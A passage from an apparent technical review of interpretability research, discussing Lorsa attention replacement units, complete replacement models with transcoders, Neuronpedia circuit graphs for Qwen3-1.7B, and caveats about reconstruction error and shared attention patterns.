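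This result is compatible with Jermyn and colleagues' finding that tying features to single heads requires more active features, though the two seem to conflict. Jermyn and colleagues compared the number of active features at the same error, while He and colleagues compared the error at the same number of active units. When extra features reduce the error only slightly, one percentage point of error can correspond to many features. The models also differed, and Lorsa can't mix patterns within a unit even when it learns its own. Still, the Lorsa result gives much less reason than Jermyn and colleagues' result to think that single-head patterns are inadequate.

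### Complete replacement models

He and colleagues wanted to replace a model's MLP layers as well, so they could trace a computation entirely through learned units. In 2025 they combined Lorsa with transcoders in a two-layer transformer and recovered its induction circuit, but the model was too limited for them to learn much else from it. Their early attempts to find Lorsa heads that feed into one another's queries or keys had failed.

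OpenMOSS at Fudan University, the group that developed Lorsa, announced complete replacement models in February 2026, according to the release notes in its *Llamascopium*. These apply the same combination to larger models. In April, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced Neuronpedia's graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, which come from a complete replacement model.

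Lorsa heads appear as nodes in these graphs. For each head, Neuronpedia lists the query and key features that contributed most to the attention score, both individually and in pairs. This explains why the head attended, but the same explanation applies to every head in its group, because they all have the same attention pattern.

The groups of units that share an attention pattern can be very large. OpenMOSS's current documentation, *Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa)*, gives example settings for Qwen3-1.7B with 16 patterns and 65,536 output directions, so 4,096 units share each pattern. The original layer has 16 heads, so with these settings an explanation of a unit's attention would be hardly more specific than an explanation of a whole head. The documentation suggests 512 patterns as a natural starting point for a layer of this size.

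The documentation also strongly recommends starting from the original model's attention weights. In Wang, Ge and colleagues' procedure for Lorsa, each original head gets an equal share of the Lorsa heads, which start in the directions where that head's output varies most. Each Lorsa head therefore begins as a piece of one original head. Training can change this, but anyone repeating the count of original heads per Lorsa head would have to check how much the result depends on the starting point.

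He et al. mostly measured the error in one layer's output, so it is less clear how well a fully replaced model behaves like the original. Lorsa generally missed more of the variance than an SAE on the same layer, as expected, because it has to compute the output from the layer's input while an SAE only has to reproduce it. The two methods tended to make large errors on the same tokens, so they may be missing the same kind of structure. Most of the Lorsa heads were also inactive.

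Low error in each layer doesn't guarantee a good replacement. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) shows this for MLP layers by comparing transcoders with sparse descriptions built from the model's own neurons. The transcoders' reconstruction error fell between those of two neuron-based versions, but when run in place of the original layers, the transcoders changed the model's predictions substantially more than any neuron-based version did. The paper also argues that many transcoder features are essentially single neurons. Lorsa has not yet been compared in this way with the original heads, under a sparsity constraint on their outputs, to see which better reproduces the whole model's predictions.
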